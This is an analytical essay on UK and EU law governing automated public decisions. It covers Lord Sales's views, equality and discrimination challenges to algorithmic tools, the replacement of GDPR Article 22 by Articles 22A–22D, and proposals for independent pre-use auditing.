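The Court of Appeal accepted that a company might want to keep its data secret, but held that the police could not pass on their equality duty. If they could not check the software themselves, they needed somebody independent to do it. Bridges won on this point because the police had not made sure that the software was unbiased. He did not have to prove that it was biased, and the court did not find that it was.

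The same argument could succeed against the invented fraud tool if the authority had never compared the tool's error rates. It would be weaker if the authority had found the threefold difference, thought about it seriously and kept using the tool. The equality duty requires "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, but not any particular result.

*Bridges* also did not prevent other forces from using the technology. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests. The force plans to put cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Shaun Thompson, whom the software had misidentified, and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's use of the technology in the High Court, but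 this did not stop the expansion. Foot's *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (2026) reports that the campaign group Liberty wants the police to pause until the government introduces the dedicated law it has promised.

### When a model learns a protected trait

If the authority knew about the difference and kept using the tool, the claimant would probably have to argue that it had discriminated against her. But when a model learns to use a protected characteristic such as race or sex, it is unclear whether this is direct discrimination or indirect discrimination, which an authority can try to justify. Sales left this problem unsolved in 2023.

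The answer may depend on how the model uses the trait. If ethnicity is one of its inputs and raises the woman's score, direct discrimination seems the better description. The programmers' neutral aim should not be a defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of pension age swim free, and pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council wanted to help people on low incomes, but the House of Lords still held that it had directly discriminated against a man of 61.

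If the model never receives ethnicity but relies on postcodes and the times of applications, the case looks more like indirect discrimination. The claimant does not have to explain why the model produces the difference. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority candidates were less likely to pass a test that civil servants had to take for promotion, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not need to prove the reason. People challenging an opaque system can therefore use figures instead of explaining how it works. They still have to get the figures, and the authority may persuade a judge that catching fraud justifies the difference.

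### Challenging the whole system

In 2019 Sales described challenges to entire algorithmic systems as a natural extension of existing law. He cited *Detention Action* (2015), in which the Court of Appeal struck down rules that rushed detained asylum seekers through their appeals. Under that approach, a judge considers the full run of cases and decides whether unfairness is built into the system. The claimant has to meet a high threshold, and a few bad decisions are not enough.

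Two years later Sales and Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, wrote the Supreme Court's judgment in *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021). The case concerned guidance on when police should tell the public about someone's child sex offences. The judges held that a policy is lawful if officials can follow it lawfully, but unlawful if its requirements make clear from the outset that a material and identifiable number of cases will be handled unlawfully. Sales has since urged caution about the academic Maria O'Sullivan's suggestion of using *Detention Action* against automated systems.

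Lord Sales's position has narrowed but not reversed. In 2019 he also cited *Gillick*, the 1980s House of Lords case from which the *A* test comes. Still, the two approaches could lead to different results for the fraud tool. If a flag only sends the claim to a caseworker, who pays the money after a fair check, the authority can say its staff are able to use the tool lawfully, and the *A* test would probably not help the claimant. If the rules say that every flag ends the claim without a chance to respond, the unfairness is obvious from the outset and the system would probably fail the test. The *A* test is therefore more useful for challenging faulty procedures than faulty scores.

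Sales pointed out in 2023 that algorithms are not the same as policies and that the law might have to develop. An official may apply a policy well or badly, but when a fixed algorithm makes an error, the fault lies in the system. At the 2% rate, the tool would have wrongly flagged 200 people in the ethnic group, so its higher error rate adds 400. Once the authority knows this, it can predict roughly how many extra people the tool will wrongly flag next year. If those extra flags are unlawful, a court could reasonably treat them as a "material and identifiable" number.

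The judgment in *A* gives reasons for not going that far: there is no legal standard for how much risk of unfairness is too much, running administrative systems is the government's job, and judges are not well equipped for statistical exercises. The last reason is the least convincing. Tomlinson and colleagues describe how statistics helped to defeat employment tribunal fees in 2017, and how a judge in another case that year rejected the statistical analysis the DWP used to defend a disability benefit rule. A judge can also compare 6% with 2% without deciding what overall error rate is acceptable, which is a harder decision and does seem better suited to ministers and Parliament.

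The *A* test therefore makes some systemic errors hard to challenge. Claimants could still use the Equality Act to challenge the ethnic disparity. But if the tool wrongly flagged 6% of people who had recently moved house, they would find it much harder to challenge the system as a whole, because they share no protected characteristic and a caseworker could still clear each of them.

### What judges can do in advance

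Sales has also changed his mind about how much judges can contribute. In 2019 he thought it "not realistic to expect the common law", the law that judges develop case by case, to play a major role. He considered it too slow and the subject too technical, and thought most of the response had to come from legislation. By August 2025 the UK still had no general AI statute, and Sales expected judicial review to fill gaps between the existing rules. He also thought it could guide officials in advance, because government lawyers take judgments into account when they advise on new systems.

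This is compatible with his caution about *Detention Action*. He wants judges to state principles in particular cases and leave officials to apply them across their systems, without the court auditing the results. Any police lawyer can learn from *Bridges*, for example, that a force must check its software for bias.

But guidance of this kind needs a steady supply of cases, and the two main examples he gave in Singapore, *Bridges* and *Johnson*, both dated from 2020. Later judgments have not always helped claimants. In *Pantellerisco* in 2021, the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to another rule about the timing of wages in Universal Credit. Sinclair quotes the court's remark about the "extraordinary complexity" of designing such a system. Officials could take that as reassurance that judges will often leave their design choices alone.

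### Putting past decisions right

By the time a claimant wins, the authority may have made thousands of decisions with the same fault. A court can quash (cancel) a decision or declare it unlawful, and has some discretion to refuse a remedy. Judges have said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows, but Sales found it hard to identify a case in which they expected chaos and still granted the remedy. He wants orders that are fair to both sides and give the authority time to repair an expensive and "generally effective" system instead of scrapping it.

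In 2022 Parliament gave judges some of the powers they need, allowing them to suspend a quashing order or limit its effect on the past. Suspending the order would give the authority time to fix the automated tool. Limiting its effect on the past could be unfair to people the tool had already flagged, who might never get their money.

Reviewing old decisions is laborious but possible. Tomlinson and colleagues report that after losing the 2017 disability benefit case, the government announced a review of about 1.6 million claims and expected around 220,000 people to receive more money. An automated system should make such a review easier if it keeps a list of everyone it flagged.

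"Generally effective" also needs careful definition. The fraud tool correctly avoids flagging 97.6% of honest claimants, yet its error rate is three times as high for one group. The authority could narrow the gap by requiring a higher score before it flags members of that group, but it would then be treating people differently because of their ethnicity. It could instead retrain the model without the details that cause most of the false flags, but the model might then catch less fraud.

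## What can data-protection law and checks before use add?

A regulator could ask the benefits authority for its fraud tool's error rates without waiting for a claimant to sue. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes guidance and can demand information from organisations and fine them. In 2023 Sales compared this system with judicial review and found strengths in both.

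### A regulator or a court

He liked the ICO's expertise and informality. Its staff can help an organisation fix a system, which a judge cannot do, and nobody has to commission "pages of legal advice from expensive counsel". Appeals against formal ICO action go to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears technical witnesses, settles disputed facts and decides whether the ICO was right. Data-protection law also brings in proportionality, which judges in ordinary judicial review seldom consider.

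The weakness of data-protection law is that little of it is settled. Few disputes reach a court, and the tribunal's rulings do not bind later cases, so organisations depend heavily on the ICO's guidance. Judicial review, by contrast, has many binding judgments.

The comparison slightly overstates the regulator's advantages, because they depend on the regulator taking action. Only the recipient of an ICO notice, normally the organisation, can appeal against it to the tribunal, so a citizen whose complaint the ICO drops has no such appeal. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action.

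Sales hoped that data-protection law and public law would inform each other. Data-protection law requires organisations to use personal data fairly, which involves balancing the individual's interests against the organisation's. This requirement is wider than procedural fairness, but judges' long experience of hearings could still help. If someone asks for human review of a computer's decision, for instance, the case law suggests first telling them what counted against them. Sales thought such lessons might even guide private companies.

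Sales cited the barrister Christopher Knight's suggestion that data-protection impact assessments could help define the *Tameside* duty of inquiry in public law. Before a high-risk use of personal data, an organisation must assess whether the use is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong for the people concerned, and how to prevent it. An authority that identified racial bias as a risk in a tool, then bought it without testing it, would struggle to argue that its inquiries were reasonable.

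A claimant may prove a breach of data-protection law and still not overturn the decision. In the litigation over sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, the Divisional Court in 2022 rejected an argument that such breaches made the decisions unlawful. Impact assessments also do not have to disclose error rates for different groups. Sales mentioned an academic proposal that companies should report how their models perform on set measures of fairness, or explain why they have not.

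### The old Article 22

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Article 22 dealt specifically with automated decisions. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the UK wording, which a public body had to work through in stages:

1. *Was the decision based "solely" on automated processing?* The £100 tax penalty was. A benefit refusal by a DWP caseworker who had genuinely reviewed a flagged claim was not, so Article 22 did not apply.
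2. *Did it have a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one?* A penalty does. A reminder to file a tax return probably does not.
3. *Did an exception apply?* The decision had to be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.
4. *Were there safeguards?* Where the exception was contract or consent, the person could ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. Where it was legal authority, the law itself had to provide suitable safeguards.

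Public bodies could rarely rely on contract or consent. Someone applying for a benefit is not making a contract with the state, and her consent means little if she needs the money to pay the rent. The GDPR's introductory text also warns against relying on consent when a public authority has much more power than the individual.

The remaining exception in Article 22 was for automated decisions authorised by law. An Act that requires an officer to make the decision, as in *Khan Properties*, does not authorise an automated one. Article 22 did not make clear whether an Act that simply gives a department the power to decide was enough. Sales said in 2023 that this left "important questions open".

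The safeguards for automated decisions authorised by law were in the Data Protection Act 2018. In certain cases the organisation had to tell the person affected in writing that a computer had made the decision, and reconsider it if asked. Sales called this a human *over* the loop, because a human became involved only on request. The safeguard was weak because it relied on people to use it, as does the right to contest a parking fine, which few drivers use.

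### Articles 22A to 22D

Parliament replaced Article 22 with four new articles in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A solely automated significant decision needs an exception | Such decisions are generally allowed, with safeguards |
| Meaning of "solely" | Not defined | No meaningful human involvement (22A) |
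| Sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity | Extra restrictions | Prohibited unless a special condition applies (22B) |
| Safeguards | Varied with the exception | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision (22C) |
| Ministers' powers | Could add further safeguards | Can also define "meaningful human involvement" and "similarly significant" effects (22D) |

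In Singapore, Sales described the main change correctly but placed the restriction on sensitive data in Article 22A, which contains the definitions. The restriction is in Article 22B. He also spoke in August 2025 as if the new articles had already replaced the old one. Under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions that the old safeguards covered, so anyone contesting an automated refusal from January 2026 still needs the old rules.

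The government calls the new regime a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, described a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An authority that automates parking fines no longer has to find an exception to a prohibition, but it still needs a lawful basis for using the driver's data and a legal power to issue fines by computer.

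The restriction on sensitive data will matter a good deal in welfare. It applies to decisions based even partly on such data, so one medical report in a disability claim is enough to trigger it. The authority then needs either the claimant's explicit consent to the use of all the data behind the decision, or a substantial public interest together with either legal authority or contractual necessity. It is less clear whether the restriction applies when a model uses postcodes that merely correlate with ethnicity.

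Sales's short summary leaves out ministers' new power to specify, in regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament, when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. This power could weaken the safeguards considerably. If ministers decided that a glance at a risk score was enough, claimants would lose their rights under Article 22C even though nobody had really thought about their cases. The common-law rule against fettering discretion would still apply, but a claimant would have to go to court to use it.

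The police have separate rules under the same Act. They can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never learn that a computer made the first decision. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision doesn't qualify if an officer could have intervened but didn't.

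Much now depends on what counts as "meaningful". In judging this, an organisation must consider under Article 22A how far profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour, produced the decision. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May (ICO, 2026). According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version remains available until the new one is final. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". By then, public bodies had spent nine months under the new articles without final guidance, in a field where Sales thinks guidance has to make up for the lack of case law.

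The ICO also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that the ICO will also produce guidance for organisations buying AI, including public bodies.

Data-protection law covers only information about human beings, as Sales pointed out, so better guidance will not help a company or a charity. Khan Properties could not have used Article 22 to challenge its £100 penalty. If an algorithm refused a charity a grant, the charity would have to rely on judicial review or a right of appeal in another Act.

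### Explaining the system's logic

Data-protection law also requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions. Under the provisions Sales described in 2023, they must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. He noted that academics disagreed about what "meaningful" required. French law is more specific. A decision based on an algorithm must include a statement of that fact, and the person affected is entitled to intelligible information about the factors used, their weights, and how much the algorithm contributed.

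The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened this right in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023. A German credit agency had produced a score predicting whether a woman would repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rules, while the lender might be unable to explain the score.

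Under this approach, the DWP could not avoid Article 22 just by having a caseworker sign each refusal. If caseworkers nearly always refused the claims that the model flagged, the score might count as the decision. In Singapore, Sales cited *SCHUFA* as an example of the EU court interpreting Article 22 broadly.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian customer had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to know which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. With that kind of explanation, the housing applicant would have learned about the gap in her address history at the first refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet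 said the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which would weigh the secret against the customer's rights.

The EU court made both rulings after the end of 2020, so neither binds British courts, though British judges may take them into account. *SCHUFA* also interpreted an article that the UK has now replaced. A British judge could still reach a similar result under Article 22A if the caseworker merely adopted a score. British courts could probably follow the ruling on explanations more easily, because people in the UK can still ask for information about automated decisions. The EU kept the original Article 22, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links to an €825 million fine for Uber.

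### Checking the system before anyone uses it

A right to an explanation helps only after an automated decision. In 2019 Sales argued that public bodies should examine code before using it, because software works so fast and uniformly that it can repeat a mistake in every similar case before the first claimant sees a lawyer. He also wanted a review after a fixed period, since some problems appear only once the software is in use.

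An early check could reveal the invented fraud tool's unequal error rates before anybody loses money. Suppose testers run the tool on old claims from 2,000 people known to be honest, half of them from the ethnic group with the higher error rate. At error rates of 6% and 2%, the tool wrongly flags 60 people in that group and 20 of the others, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 people in each half, the figures would be about six and two, which could easily be chance. A useful test therefore needs a lot of data, including data on ethnicity.

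Sales doubted that departments or Parliament had the expertise to do this well. He therefore proposed an algorithm commission, staffed by "coding technicians, with lawyers and ethicists to assist them". Companies would show it their secret code in confidence. It would invite comments from the public and publish as much of its findings as it could.

In 2023 Sales added that a public authority could ask the commission to certify a system, or give an opinion on it, before adopting it. This would be a practical way to get the independent check for bias that *Bridges* allows. Courts could also refer technical questions to the commission, and the commission could refer human rights questions to the courts.

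Sales compared his idea with a scheme proposed by Rebecca Williams. In her scheme, a verifier would see commercially sensitive information, as the patent office does, and award something like a kitemark, the British symbol showing that a product meets a standard. A mark is easy for a council to understand, but it covers only the version the experts tested. If the supplier later retrains the model, somebody has to decide whether the mark still applies.

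Sales also imagined two stronger versions of the commission. One would regulate important digital services much as other bodies regulate water or electricity, making sure everyone could use them and they met proper standards. The other would resemble a constitutional court, enforcing basic principles and human rights in code.

He admitted that proper scrutiny "will not be cheap", but thought the cost proportionate to the risks. The cost of Robodebt supports this view, since a commission would not need to prevent many failures on that scale to pay for itself. It would, however, have to concentrate on systems that could do serious harm and leave most simple tools alone.

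Rule by experts is a harder problem. Sales acknowledged the danger of "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite" and relied on openness to reduce it. But the commission would mainly examine things the public cannot see. It could publish the 6% and 2% error rates without revealing any code, and people could argue about whether the difference was acceptable, but they would still have to trust the commission's explanation for it.

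The constitutional version is therefore the least convincing, because deciding how much extra fraud to tolerate to reduce mistakes about one group is a political choice. Sales himself called the direction and content of code "inevitably political issues". A body that reports the facts and leaves ministers to answer for the choice would be easier to defend.

Private systems would be difficult to cover because their makers are scattered around the world, and the commission would first have to find the important ones. Sales accepted that the commission might have to examine many private systems after release. The government has more control over the systems it buys, because it can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier submits its system for inspection.

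In Singapore, Sales compared several ways of regulating automated government but did not mention the commission. He was still not satisfied with relying on courts alone. In November 2025, he acknowledged that judicial review was neither the only nor the main way to regulate AI.

### What exists instead

The UK has relied mainly on soft law, meaning guidance that is meant to influence conduct but has no legal force. The previous government published five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. Its buying guidelines recommended that public bodies assess a system's likely effects and decide in advance what would make them stop using it. Sales saw the appeal of letting each body adapt the guidance to its own work, but he also reported the obvious criticism that nothing compels an authority to follow it, especially one that is automating to save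 money.

Public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with people directly. Sales described it in 2023 as a list of information that authorities should collect, including details of training and test data. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. Compliance was poor at first. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published by that January. The Public Law Project had listed more tools than that two years earlier, without access to departments' files. Even a complete record is only the department's own description, and no independent expert has to approve it.

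Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill in September 2024 to turn much of this guidance into law. It would have required public authorities to assess the impact of an algorithmic system before using it and to publish a transparency record. Ministers did not back the bill, relying instead on data-protection law and the existing standard. The bill would have given claimants a clear duty to enforce. But authorities would largely have assessed themselves, whereas the commission Sales proposed would have brought in outsiders who could read the code.

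The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. Systems that help decide who gets public services and benefits are generally classed as high-risk. Their developers must take steps against biased training data and make the results understandable to the people who use the systems. Sales said this moved the burden from public bodies to their contractors. That is largely true, but many public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

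Sales overstated the Act's ban on predicting crime when he said it covered systems that assess the risk of a person committing an offence. The ban applies only if the assessment is based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. The Act allows a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Durham's tool took account of criminal history, so whether the ban would cover it would depend on how officers used it. He also said in August 2025 that the EU was "scheduled" to ban some predictive policing, although the ban had applied since February.

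Sales called the Act "extremely precautionary" and worried that it might hold back useful services. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, has since postponed the Act's most demanding duties, those for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems used for public benefits. Until then, anyone in the EU who is refused benefits by an automated decision must rely mainly on the original Article 22 and their own country's public law.
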